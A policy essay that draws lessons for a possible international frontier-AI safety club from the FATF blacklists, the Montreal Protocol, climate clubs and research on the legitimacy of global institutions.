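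In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) tested both halves of this argument. She found that listing led international banks to move resources away from the listed countries and significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. These laws are a sensible measure because the FATF specifies what they should contain. But passing one is among the easier tasks on an action plan, so we can infer little from this result about whether listing also speeds up the harder ones.

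International Monetary Fund economists Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated the financial penalty of grey-listing in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Hundreds of things can affect how much foreign money a country attracts, and estimates may depend on which ones researchers control for. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to select the relevant ones from a long list. They found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Their separate estimates were 3.0% for direct investment, 2.9% for portfolio investment, and 3.6% for other inflows, such as bank loans.

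These effects are very large. A country with a GDP of $50 billion would lose $3.8 billion of foreign capital. However, the method can only control for factors in the data. If a corruption scandal frightens investors and also leads to a bad evaluation, part of the loss attributed to the list may come from the scandal.

Other researchers have found no financial penalty. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, repeated the earlier test of cross-border bank liabilities, the money that foreign banks have at stake in a country, with a more complete record of which countries were on the lists and when, and the effect disappeared. They later found no significant link between listing and portfolio investment, direct investment or World Bank assistance. They also accounted for countries joining and leaving the lists at different times, which can distort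 the results of the standard statistical method when it compares newly listed countries with those already on the list.

They then examined how banks decide where to do business. Banks have to consult dozens of official lists, which often disagree, and they pay specialist companies for up-to-date information on individual clients. A bank that already knows a good deal about a Bulgarian company learns little more from Bulgaria's place on the grey list. This plausibly explains the lack of an effect among large banks with plenty of information, but it is less convincing for a small bank that finds it cheaper to avoid a whole country.

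Listing could still do harm despite a null result. Evaluations come out more than a year before a country is listed, so investors may leave early, and a comparison of the periods just before and after listing would miss the loss. Averages over many countries may also hide serious damage to a few. But the estimate of 7.6% of GDP now looks too high to rely on, and the true average effect may well be small.

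Governments may respond to the list even if being on it does them no financial harm, because they expect it to. The GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, notes that views differ on how much listed countries suffer, but that their officials and bankers worry about it a lot. Case-Ruchala and Nance call the result a "rational myth". Governments pass the laws to avoid a penalty that seldom comes, and people take the new laws as evidence that the penalty works.

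This matters for an AI club that wants to copy the list, because a threat based on a mistaken belief works only until governments discover the mistake. Frontier developers also depend much more on a few suppliers of chips and capital than on the goodwill of many banks, so a public list of unsafe AI jurisdictions might worry no one unless those suppliers acted on it.

### Laws on paper and results in practice

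In a 2022 report on compliance with its standards, the FATF found that 76% of countries had adopted satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that practice lagged far behind. About half of the 120 jurisdictions it examined had the laws needed to find out who really owns or controls a company, but only 9% were meeting the FATF's requirements for using them effectively.

Some of this gap should close with time, because laws come before results, but the FATF has already had more than thirty years. Governments also have a reason to stop at legislation. Passing a law satisfies foreign assessors and takes little effort, while prosecuting launderers requires skilled staff and can offend powerful people. A country with a lax financial centre also profits from the money that passes through it, and most of the victims live elsewhere.

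In response, the FATF has put more weight on results in its new round of evaluations. Countries now receive a list of the most important improvements and have three years to make them (FATF, 2026). The round began with reports on Belgium and Malaysia in October 2025, and the FATF adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026. It has completed too few of these evaluations to tell whether the emphasis on results changes what countries do.

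We can measure the gap between laws and results only because assessors grade them separately. With a single grade for each country, the rise in legal compliance from 36% to 76% would have looked like success. An AI club should also give two grades, one for whether a country's law requires developers to test their models and another for whether the tests would catch a dangerous model.

### Lighter treatment of powerful members

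The FATF has put some of its own members on its lists, including South Africa and Turkey, and has also threatened suspension. In 2012 it warned Turkey that it would suspend the country's membership in February 2013 unless Turkey strengthened its laws (Congressional Research Service, 2012). Turkey's parliament passed a new law against terrorist financing about two weeks before the deadline.

But neither the United States nor China has been on the grey list, even though both have serious weaknesses. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States the lowest possible grade for its rules on identifying company owners. A 2021 law required companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, which removed most of the law's effect. A small country that made such an exemption during an action plan would have remained on the grey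 list.

The formula for listing explains this better than open favouritism does. It counts poor grades, and the United States had good grades in most other areas. One severe gap in a large financial centre can therefore matter less than six moderate problems in a small one, even though the large centre handles far more criminal money. An AI club that copied the formula could approve a country that did well on ten safety outcomes but failed to stop its leading developer from releasing a dangerous model. A better formula would treat a few outcomes as essential and require a review if a country failed any of them.

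Since October 2024, the FATF has tried to focus on the countries that pose the greatest risk to the financial system. Among those with poor evaluations, it now gives priority to its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with financial-sector assets above $10 billion (FATF 2024). The earlier threshold was $5 billion. The new criteria should make it harder for large countries to avoid attention, but they do not change which grades count as poor.

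### Poor countries and charities

For years, most countries on the grey list were poor or middle-income. Their governments often lacked the staff to prepare for an evaluation, let alone carry out an action plan, and little of the world's criminal money passed through their banks. If listing reduces investment, it does the most harm to people who had nothing to do with the offence. Even if investment doesn't fall, the country has used scarce officials' time on rules that may matter less to its people than a better tax office would.

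Defenders see the list as a form of help. IFC Review's *A United Front* describes grey-listing as a way of working with a country to strengthen its laws, which should attract investment and keep stolen money from leaving. But the FATF conceded part of the criticism in its 2024 changes. The least developed countries now come up for review only if they pose a significant risk, and they can have two years to improve instead of one.

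Charities have a stronger complaint. The FATF asked countries to protect non-profit organisations from terrorists who might use them to raise money, and some governments responded by restricting charities in general. Banks also closed charities' accounts or delayed payments to war zones. In 2023 the FATF admitted that misuse of its recommendation had caused a "chilling effect" on legitimate humanitarian work. It revised the recommendation to make clear that it covers only some non-profit organisations and that countries should match their measures to the risk.

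In June 2026 the FATF also changed its recommendation on terrorist sanctions so that they would not block humanitarian aid (FATF 2026). These corrections came many years after charities had raised the problem, and they depend on the same governments that misused the earlier rule. A government that wants to silence its critics can still claim to be following an international standard, and assessors have to be willing to mark it down for doing too much as well as too little.

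Governments could misuse an AI safety standard in a similar way. One might cite a rule on monitoring dangerous models to justify reading its citizens' conversations with chatbots. Founders could limit this by having assessors check for excessive measures from the first evaluation, which the FATF did not do.

### Who writes the rules

The FATF's roughly 40 members write rules that about 160 other jurisdictions have promised to follow. Poorer countries can comment through public consultations and their regional bodies, but Transparency International's *The FATF process and low and middle income countries* reports that most research on the subject finds that they have too little say. The FATF could reply that 200 governments would never have agreed on such demanding rules. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about starting small supports this reply, but it explains only why the founders wrote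 the first rules, not why countries that have followed them for twenty years still have no vote on the next ones.

Under its Guest Initiative, the FATF has begun to let more countries from the regional bodies attend its meetings in their own right. Jamaica and Nigeria attended for the first time in October 2025, alongside Kenya. The following February, the members agreed to give the regional bodies a larger role in the FATF's work, and in June they launched a Global Strategy Group in which the chairs of the regional bodies advise the president. An association of central banks and regulators from 83 developing economies also became an observer.

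These reforms give outsiders information and a chance to object early, which can matter a good deal in a body that decides by consensus, but they don't give outsiders a vote. Jamaica can explain in a meeting why a proposal would damage its banks, but if the members adopt it anyway, those banks still have to follow it.

### Russia's suspension

Russia joined the FATF in 2003. Four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the FATF barred it from leadership and advisory roles and from taking part in standard-setting and peer reviews. On 24 February 2023, the first anniversary of the invasion, the FATF suspended Russia's membership. It had never suspended a member before, according to *FATF Suspends the Russian Federation's Membership* (2023), a note by the American law firm Debevoise.

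The FATF suspended Russia in 2023 on grounds that had little to do with Russian banking law. It said Russia's actions grossly violated the commitment to international cooperation and mutual respect on which members had agreed to work together. It also mentioned reports of arms trading with countries under United Nations sanctions, and cyberattacks from Russia. Nobody had assessed whether Russia's foreign policy was acceptable when it applied to join. The members in effect added a values test and applied it to a state that had been a member for twenty years.

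The FATF decides by consensus, and Russia can hardly have agreed to this decision, so in practice the FATF's version of consensus did not let the accused member protect itself. Wassenaar's founding document would not have let its members do the same, and Russia continues to block their decisions.

Under its suspension, Russia has lost its influence in the FATF but must still follow the standards and pay its contributions. It has also kept all its rights in the Eurasian Group, a regional body that includes China, India and several of Russia's neighbours. Suspension has some advantages over expulsion. If Russia had been expelled, it could have declared that the standards no longer applied to it, and the other members would have lost their claim to evaluate it. Suspension also lets them reward better behaviour by lifting the restrictions. They consider doing so at every meeting, but had not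 done so as of June 2026.

Ukraine wanted much more than a suspension. It had repeatedly called for Russia's exclusion in the year before, according to MyInd's *FATF cancels Russian membership over Ukraine war* (2023), and has since pressed for Russia to be put on the black list. The FATF has not publicly explained why it has done neither. One likely reason is that China, India, Saudi Arabia and other members with close ties to Russia would have had to agree. It was probably easier to persuade them to accept a suspension, which has no end date but can be lifted by members at any meeting, than to expel Russia or restrict their own banks' dealings with it.

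The lists are also meant to identify failures in a country's controls on illicit money, and Russia's last evaluation, in 2019, was fairly good. Putting Russia on the black list because of the war would have turned a technical assessment into a form of sanctions. Other governments that disagreed with Western foreign policy might then have stopped trusting the evaluations or refused to admit assessors.

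The argument against listing has weakened since 2019, however. In February 2024 the FATF (2024) expressed concern about Russia's growing financial links with countries under countermeasures, and about the risk that Russia was helping to fund weapons programmes. The lists exist to deal with these dangers. A new evaluation might well put Russia on the grey list on technical grounds alone, but suspension has not made an evaluation easier to arrange. Russia meanwhile presents itself as a member in good standing of the wider network. In June 2024 its financial monitoring agency pointed to Russia's presidency of the Eurasian Group (Report.az, *FATF maintains Russia's suspended membership status*, 2024).

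Governments that wanted stronger measures have acted without the FATF, much as Wassenaar members have with export controls. The EU can name high-risk countries itself, according to the European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level*, and it has since added Russia to its list. In October 2026, Daily News' *Європейські банки позбуваються російських клієнтів* reported that European banks were increasingly blocking the accounts of people with Russian passports. Neither the FATF nor their own governments have told banks in Shanghai and Dubai to do the same, so much of the money can go there instead.

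## How benefits and penalties bring outsiders in

China, India and the Emirates could each qualify for an AI club and still decide not to join. Safety rules delay products, open laboratories to foreigners and cost money, so a government will accept them only if the benefits of membership outweigh these burdens. The OECD can admit members slowly because countries are waiting to join. A frontier-AI club may have no countries waiting, because the states it most needs also have the most to give up.

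### When joining pays

Let *B* be the value of the benefits that only members receive, *P* the penalties a state avoids by joining, and *C* the cost of complying. Joining is worthwhile if *B* + *P* is at least *C*. Benefits that outsiders also enjoy do not count towards *B*. For example, India would be safer if American developers tested their models properly, whether or not it joined the club.

The benefits of joining often grow with membership. Suppose compliance costs 10, there are no penalties, and each existing member adds 2 to what a newcomer gains, perhaps by sharing its incident reports. A state that joins four others gains 8, for a net loss of 2. With five members it breaks even, and with six it has a net gain of 2. A club of three therefore cannot attract a fourth member, but a club of six keeps growing, because each newcomer makes membership more attractive to the next state. If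 ten states all joined, each would be 8 better off, but none wants to join first.

The tipping point rises if outsiders share in the benefits. If an outsider gains 1 from each member, each member adds only 1 to its incentive to join, and the club needs ten members before it grows by itself. If outsiders get the full 2, no number of members is enough. Penalties lower the tipping point. In the original example, if each member also imposes a penalty worth 0.5 on every outsider, the tipping point falls from five members to four.

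Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved for a simple model that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation when nobody can force them to cooperate. What counts as small depends on the problem, and ranges from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

### Treaties that wait for enough members

A minimum-participation clause delays a treaty until enough states have ratified it. Suppose the ten states in the example agree that their treaty will take effect after seven ratifications. A government that ratifies early pays nothing until six others have ratified, and each of the seven then gains 12 at a cost of 10. The eighth state would gain 14, so it has good reason to join. A threshold of five would be too low, because each member would have only four partners and would lose 2 overall.

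When a few states cause most of a problem, the threshold for a treaty to take effect should depend on which states join as well as how many. Article 16 of the *Montreal Protocol* required eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986, so minor consumers could not have brought the treaty into force on their own.

The Kyoto Protocol had a similar clause, but Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, concludes that it did little to change behaviour. The treaty needed ratification by industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36%, refused, and the rest could not reach the threshold without Russia. Russia had already received more emission allowances than it needed. Before they would ratify, Canada and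 Japan insisted on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorbed. The clause kept the treaty from binding only a few countries, but it also put the last countries needed to reach the threshold in a strong position to demand concessions.

It also did nothing about free-riding by countries that stayed outside. For frontier AI, a clause requiring both the United States and China to ratify would assure each that its developers would not face the rules alone. But either country could then delay the whole agreement by not ratifying, and dangerous development could continue in the meantime.

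### How the Montreal Protocol reached every country

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a demanding treaty that brought in reluctant states. Any state could join by ratifying it, without a vote by existing members.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 1987 | Governments agree to freeze and then halve their use of the main CFCs |
| January 1989 | The treaty takes effect |
| January 1990 | Members must stop importing CFCs from non-members |
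| June 1990 | Members agree to phase out CFCs entirely and to create a fund for developing countries |
| June 1991 | China joins |
| June 1992 | India joins |
| January 1993 | Developing-country members must stop exporting CFCs to non-members |
| September 2009 | The last remaining country ratifies |

Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries that used few CFCs could delay each cut by ten years. They still had to meet the same final standard as everyone else, so admitting them did not weaken it. Rich countries had to give up nearly all CFCs by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. The treaty varied its members' obligations, as Gilligan recommends, but only temporarily.

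The fund paid developing countries' compliance costs. Rich countries financed it on the same scale as their United Nations contributions, and had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007. In the joining condition, the fund lowered *C* and the trade rules raised *P*.

Barrett considers the trade restrictions the main incentive. A country that stayed out could not sell members CFCs or products containing them, such as refrigerators. Members had also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics, though experts found this impracticable. Barrett reports that the threat was enough, so members never had to impose the restrictions.

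Outsiders believed the threat to ban imports from them because a ban would have helped the members. When some countries restrict a chemical, factories can move to countries that don't, which economists call leakage. Banning imports from non-members protects members' companies from competition from those factories, so members have little reason to back down. The treaty also limited consumption, not just production, which left members less room to replace their own CFCs with imports.

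The trade rules put more pressure on outsiders as membership grew. The first members consumed most of the world's CFCs, so outsiders could count on less than a fifth of the market, and that share shrank with every new ratification. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes this as a tipping point that all but forced the remaining countries to join.

But the trade rules probably do not explain why India and China, the two most important latecomers, joined. India had been planning to expand its production and use of CFCs, and initially resisted joining. Both countries had large home markets, which made a ban on exports less of a threat, and both joined only after the members had agreed to create the fund. This suggests that penalties were enough for small trading countries, while large developing ones also needed money, though the evidence is not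 conclusive because the import ban took effect in the same year.

UNEP's *Article 4* also let members exempt a non-member from the import ban if they found that it fully complied with the treaty and had reported its data. An AI club could use such a clause for Taiwan, whose companies could prove their compliance without Taiwan becoming a member.

Some of the Montreal Protocol's success came from favourable circumstances. Ozone loss harmed every country, mainly by causing skin cancer, and replacing CFCs was fairly cheap. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the substitutes, so they stood to gain from a ban. Few of these advantages apply to AI. A leading developer cannot replace its most capable model with a safe substitute that does the same work at a similar price, and governments disagree about how large the danger is.

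### Nordhaus's climate club

Greenhouse gases are much harder to control than CFCs because they come from almost every part of an economy. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed a club whose members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a tariff on imports from non-members.

In his simplest model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price of *θγ*, where *γ* is the worldwide harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide and *θ* is the country's share of world output. If a tonne does $25 of harm, a country with a tenth of world output charges polluters only $2.50, because it ignores the harm to other countries. Groups of countries can set higher prices, but they stay small. If all countries are identical, the only stable groups have two or three members, because a larger group would set a higher price and each member would save more by leaving.

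The tariff gives countries a reason to stay. It applies at the same rate to all goods from non-members, whatever their carbon content. A tariff based on carbon content misses most emissions, although it sounds fairer. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so foreign tariffs on carbon would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

Nordhaus examines the choice the United States faces when all other high-income countries have joined a club with a price of $25. The figures are annual gains in billions of 2011 dollars.

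| | United States joins | United States stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Much of the $44.1 billion comes from tariffs that the United States would collect as a member, and that income would disappear as the remaining outsiders joined. But Nordhaus estimates that if the United States were the only region outside the club, a 2% tariff would cost it $10 billion, more than the $8.2 billion it would save by avoiding the carbon price.

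The full model divides the world into 15 regions and tests 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joins at any price. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2% or more brings in every region. At $50, a tariff of at least 5% achieves more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, most regions prefer to pay the tariff, and the club achieves very little unless the tariff is close to 10%, the highest rate tested.

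The club fails at a target carbon price of $100 because the cost of complying rises steeply with the carbon price while the cost of the tariff stays the same. At moderate tariffs, aiming for $100 produces a lower average carbon price worldwide than aiming for $50. A penalty of a given size can therefore enforce a rule only up to a certain strictness, and founders who demand more than that may achieve less than they would with a weaker rule. In an AI club, a penalty large enough to make states report incidents might be far too small to make them halt a valuable training run.

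The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, which is an important advantage for the club. Nordhaus proposes that governments first change trade law to forbid retaliation, and he warns that tying climate policy to trade could damage a trading system that took decades to build. Barrett adds that severe penalties tend to be less believable, and that outsiders may see them as illegitimate if a few countries decide what everyone else must do.

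Penalties must also apply to members that break the rules. Otherwise a country could sign to escape the tariff and then carry on as before. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30%, in a later period, but it could demand a looser limit for that period before agreeing to it. World Trade Organization rules instead let the injured party impose the penalty. In 2003 the United States dropped illegal tariffs on steel shortly before European counter-tariffs were due to take effect.

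Who founds the club matters as much as the tariff. Farid Farrokhi and Ahmad Lashkaripour estimated in 2025 that a club like Nordhaus's could achieve 33% to 68% of the ideal cut in emissions, depending on whether the EU started it alone, with the US, or with both the US and China.

### A climate club without penalties

The Climate Club that governments created has little in common with Nordhaus's proposal except its name. The G7's *Terms of Reference for the Climate Club* (2022) opens it to "climate-ambitious countries" that commit to the Paris Agreement and to cutting industrial emissions. Members compare policies, try to agree on definitions of clean steel and cement, and can choose to help developing countries. They do not have to adopt a carbon price, and outsiders pay no tariff.

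The club had 36 countries at its launch in December 2023, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which runs its interim secretariat with the OECD. By May 2025 it had 46 members, but China and India were not among them. Its recent work includes the OECD's *Climate Club Financial Toolkit 2026 Update* (2026), a guide to financing cleaner industry. Such advice can be useful, but a country that wants to keep its coal-fired steelworks loses nothing whether it joins or not.

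In May 2026 China did help to found another voluntary group, a coalition with Brazil and the EU to make national carbon markets more compatible. It also imposes no trade penalties, and by November it had 13 members. A forum with few obligations can evidently attract important states, and members can use it to agree on how to measure emissions, which any later penalty would require. But its size is a poor guide to how much its members will cut emissions.

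Demand for smaller coalitions is growing as universal negotiations struggle. After the United Nations climate conference in Turkey ended on 22 November 2026 without an overall agreement, German researchers and campaigners called for ambitious countries to form their own groups, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Alliance of climate-ambitious countries needed as COP31 ends without deal* (2026). Without some benefit or penalty, those groups would attract mainly countries that already intended to act.

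### What an AI club could offer

Advanced chips are the strongest benefit an AI club could offer the Emirates and India, which need many of them for their planned data centres. But chips count towards *B* only if a state cannot get them without joining. American-led schemes already offer some partners access to chips and models, and a government that can buy what it needs through such a scheme has no reason to also accept inspections from a safety club.

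Chips also give members less leverage after delivery, since nobody can easily take them back. Renting out computing power preserves more of it, because the supplier can cut off access the day a member expels an inspector. For the same reason, a government that wants technological independence will value rented chips less.

Members can also withdraw access to their best models at any time. That access would be valuable to a country with no leading developer. It is less valuable to China, which has strong models of its own, and to everyone when developers publish the weights of a good model for free.

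Safety research is an awkward benefit to reserve for members, because withholding it from outsiders can harm members too. When a Chinese laboratory is about to train a dangerous system, for example, American citizens are safer if the laboratory knows how to test that system properly. The ozone treaty's trade ban did not have this drawback, because members gained from enforcing it. An AI club would do better to publish most testing methods and reserve only the research that would also help a developer build more powerful models.

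Help with security might include warnings about attacks and advice on protecting model weights from theft. India and the Emirates could benefit considerably, since their large new data centres are attractive targets. China is unlikely to let American experts inspect its networks, and the Americans would be equally reluctant to explain their defences to China.

A club could also offer to pay for compliance, as the Montreal fund does. For example, it could train inspectors and finance testing centres in countries that lack them. This would suit India better than China, because China can afford its own testing and would mainly lose secrecy and time by complying.

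### Penalties and a state already under sanctions

The closest equivalent to Montreal's trade ban would be for members to refuse AI services from developers that do not follow the safety rules. The threat would be fairly believable because the ban would protect members' own developers, much as the CFC ban protected chemical companies. Without it, they would pay for testing and lose customers to cheaper rivals that skipped it. But free downloads are harder to stop at the border than refrigerators, and a developer with hundreds of millions of customers at home might accept losing the rest.

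A penalty that a state already suffers gives it a reason to join only if joining would end the penalty. Suppose the American restrictions on chip sales do 6 units of harm to China, on the same scale as the earlier example. If the restrictions would continue after China joined the club, they add nothing to *P*. If members promised to lift them on entry, they would add the full 6. If Chinese companies learned to make half of the missing chips themselves, the promise would add only 3.

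The promise to lift chip restrictions would still be valuable to China at present, because it makes so few advanced chips. But a safety agreement would not remove the military reasons for withholding chips, so Chinese leaders might reasonably doubt that the restrictions would stay lifted. The chips would also let Chinese developers train more powerful systems, which would increase the danger that the members want the agreement to reduce.

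The effect of new penalties, like that of the FATF's grey list, depends on what governments expect to lose. China has already had years to prepare for losing access to American technology, and each new restriction gives it another reason to build its own supply. Repeated threats may therefore have less effect on China each time, whereas the Emirates and India have no comparable domestic industry to fall back on.

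### How much coverage a club needs

A simple model posted on an internet forum in 2026 applies the joining condition to frontier AI and adds the temptation to cheat. A developer can stay out, join and follow the rules, or join and secretly break them. The value of membership rises with coverage, *c*, the share of relevant frontier capacity that is both inside the club and credibly verified. The model's numbers are invented to illustrate the logic.

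In the example, membership is worth 0.8*c*, where *c* is coverage, and compliance costs 0.2. A developer judged to have cheated loses 1.46, through a fine or the loss of a licence. Inspectors catch a cheat 50% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest developer 6% of the time. An honest developer therefore gains 0.8*c* − 0.2 − 0.06 × 1.46 on average, which is positive only if coverage exceeds about 36%.

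The United States matters a great deal to such a club. If coverage means computing power, a club of every other country would reach at most 28%, which is below the threshold, because the United States holds 72%. A club that included the United States would pass the threshold easily if inspectors could check what American developers were doing. If they could verify only half of the American capacity, coverage would fall to 36%.

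Larger fines deter cheating but also discourage honest developers from joining, because they could be fined by mistake. With coverage of 60%, an honest developer in the example gains 0.19 by joining. If the chance of a false accusation rose from 6% to 20%, that developer would do slightly better by staying out, and one that had already joined would do slightly better by cheating. More accurate inspections therefore work better than harsher penalties, because they make both joining and honesty more attractive.

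The weakest assumption is that a developer outside the club always gains nothing. In practice, an outsider benefits when its rivals accept limits, because it faces less risk from their systems and can overtake them while they wait for test results. If an outsider gained half as much from rising coverage as a member did, the threshold would double to about 72%, which is roughly the entire American share. If it gained as much as a member, it would not join at any level of coverage unless the club paid it or threatened it with a new penalty.

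## Whether outsiders and publics accept a club's rules

A state may join a club to escape a penalty and still think the club had no right to impose it. Suppose twelve countries refuse AI services from any developer that skips their safety tests. A Kenyan company then has to pass those tests to sell there, although no Kenyan helped to write them. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two senses of legitimacy. The twelve have legitimacy in the normative sense if they have a moral right to set that condition, and in the sociological sense if Kenyans believe they have that right, which a survey can measure.

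Buchanan and Keohane mainly discuss the moral question, but they also argue that institutions need wide acceptance to work. Countries disagree about what a perfectly just institution would look like, so they need a less demanding standard for deciding which imperfect ones to support.

### When a club has a right to make rules

If an institution has a right to rule, people have some reason to respect its rules even when they dislike a particular one. A tennis club member has such a reason because she agreed to the rules when she joined. Outsiders never agreed, so a club whose rules affect them needs another justification.

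Buchanan and Keohane reject the consent of states, the most obvious candidate, as the basis for legitimacy. They argue that a government that abuses its own people has no legitimacy to pass on, and that requiring every state's consent would give dictators a veto. The consent of democracies counts for more, but it isn't enough either. A poor democracy that stayed out of the World Trade Organization would suffer so much that its participation is "hardly voluntary". Democratic governments also tend to neglect the interests of foreigners. A worldwide democracy might correct this, but the political institutions and shared public life it would need do not exist.

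Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, the "Complex Standard", gives weight to the continuing consent of democracies that respect human rights, though a few of them may refuse. The institution should also not persist in violating basic human rights, should provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and should act roughly in line with its stated goals and procedures. Its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better. These are presumptions rather than strict conditions, so an institution that prevents great harm may be legitimate despite failing one of them.

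Outsiders also need enough information to check whether the institution meets these conditions, and a way to challenge its goals as well as its performance. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car, so the buyer can reasonably assume the worst. An AI club would have better reasons for some of its secrecy, because publishing a full report on how a model helped design a pathogen would be dangerous. But it could publish its grades and the reasons for them, and show the rest in confidence to independent experts, including some from non-member countries.

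We can use Buchanan and Keohane's standard to compare the three tests, although they did not write about admission rules. A club of democracies would easily obtain democratic consent, but the standard does not require every member to be a democracy, so a club that included the United States, India and China could also meet it. A values test may even worsen the neglect of foreigners, because members would answer only to their own voters. If a club with China were feasible and would prevent more harm, the narrower club would have a weaker claim to legitimacy.

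A capacity test admits the states that can do most to prevent the harm, but gives no say to those that would only suffer from it. It can also produce a body that cannot act. Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution loses legitimacy if its procedures predictably defeat its own goals, and Wassenaar's consensus rule has done something like this since 2022.

A commitment test fits the standard best, provided assessors publish their findings. Outsiders can then see whether powerful members get special treatment, which is the most likely way for such a test to fail. Buchanan and Keohane cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) relaxed its lending standards in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons. An AI club would have the same problem if it excused an American developer for something it punished in an Emirati one.

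### Good results or a fair say

Defenders of small clubs argue that people will accept an unrepresentative body if it solves the problem. Critics reply that the excluded countries will resent it however well it performs. Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change*, calls acceptance earned through results "output legitimacy" and acceptance earned through fair and inclusive procedures "input legitimacy".

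The climate negotiations offer evidence for both sides. At Copenhagen in 2009, two weeks of talks in the full United Nations conference failed to produce a treaty. A small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, then agreed on a short political statement, which later became part of the United Nations climate agreements. But governments left out of such small meetings have strongly criticized them.

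As a compromise, the political theorist Robyn Eckersley has proposed a Climate Council of eight to 23 members that would include "the most capable, the most responsible and the most vulnerable" countries. They would negotiate a deal among themselves and then submit it to all the parties to the climate convention. Falkner doubts that this would satisfy either side. Adding vulnerable countries would bring the old disagreements into the smaller group, while the countries outside would still resist decisions made without them. The large emitters mostly want the freedom to set their own targets, which they can have in a universal body.

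Falkner also questions the comparison with trade that often inspires such proposals. The leading trading powers could make progress in small groups under the GATT because they all wanted lower tariffs. Large emitters share an interest in avoiding expensive cuts, so negotiating in private does not make them more ambitious. The United States and China might similarly agree not to demand much of each other's AI developers. But each would also be safer if the other's developers took more care, so they may have more to agree on than large emitters do.

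An AI safety club would find it unusually hard to earn acceptance through results, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen, whereas scientists can measure the ozone layer. The club could publish how many dangerous flaws its tests had found before release, which would at least show that the tests were doing something. But after ten years without a catastrophe, some people would still conclude that the rules had worked and others that they were never necessary.

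### Experiments on public support

Gampfer (2016), in *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC*, tested public support for climate clubs on representative samples in the United States and India. Support for clubs was low, but it rose when a club combined benefits for members with sanctions on outsiders. People may dislike paying for a climate policy when other countries benefit from it for free. However, the United States and India are large emitters that most designers of a climate club would want as members, so their citizens' approval of sanctions is poor evidence that people in the sanctioned countries would accept them.

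In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) studied which qualities of an organisation increase people's confidence in it. In late 2016 they surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most respondents read a short favourable statement about the United Nations or the IMF, for example that the United Nations discusses military conflicts in public meetings. They then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. A control group gave ratings without reading a statement.

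| What the statement said about the organisation | Increase in confidence, in points |
|---|---|
| It benefits democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| It makes decisions efficiently | 0.460 |
| It makes decisions openly | 0.425 |
| It distributes benefits equally | 0.383 |
| It solves problems effectively | 0.368 |
| It gives countries an equal say | 0.256 |

All six effects were statistically significant when Dellmuth and colleagues combined the results for security, economic and climate policy. The largest was about the same size as the difference between the control group's confidence in the United Nations Security Council and its confidence in the IMF. Both procedures and results mattered, so neither defenders nor critics of small clubs can claim that the public cares only about their side of the argument.

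An equal say had the smallest effect, and it was not significant in any of the three policy areas taken separately. This is some evidence against the view that unequal influence bothers people most. But almost every country already belongs to the United Nations and the IMF, so respondents were not judging a body that had shut their country out. The researchers also used only favourable statements, and people usually react more strongly to bad news. News that a club had excluded their own country might well have a larger effect.

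None of the statements had a significant effect on confidence in the United Nations' climate work. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people may already have formed firm opinions about it after several well-publicised summits. Few people have firm opinions about an AI safety body that does not exist yet, so its early conduct could influence public opinion more.

The most recent evidence on AI comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg 2026). In December 2025, the researchers surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. The researchers randomly varied whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. This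 let them estimate how much each feature mattered.

Respondents were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. They were only about three points more likely to choose an international rule than a national one, although the gap was larger for AI in war. People in five of the countries preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Public support for international rules is therefore weakest in the United States and China, the two countries that a frontier-AI regime needs most.

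That does not mean the Chinese public would oppose such a regime. Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than people elsewhere did, though Lundgren and Tallberg think this probably reflects how people in different countries use rating scales. The researchers did not ask who should write international rules or belong to the body that enforces them. A Brazilian who prefers international rules to national ones might still object to rules written by the G7.

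### Objections to exclusive AI groups

China's government has objected to exclusive AI groups for several years. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposed forming such groups to hold back other countries' AI, and called for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use the technology, whatever their political system. In June 2026 the G7 discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models. As the summit ended, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a global AI organisation that China was setting up (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*).

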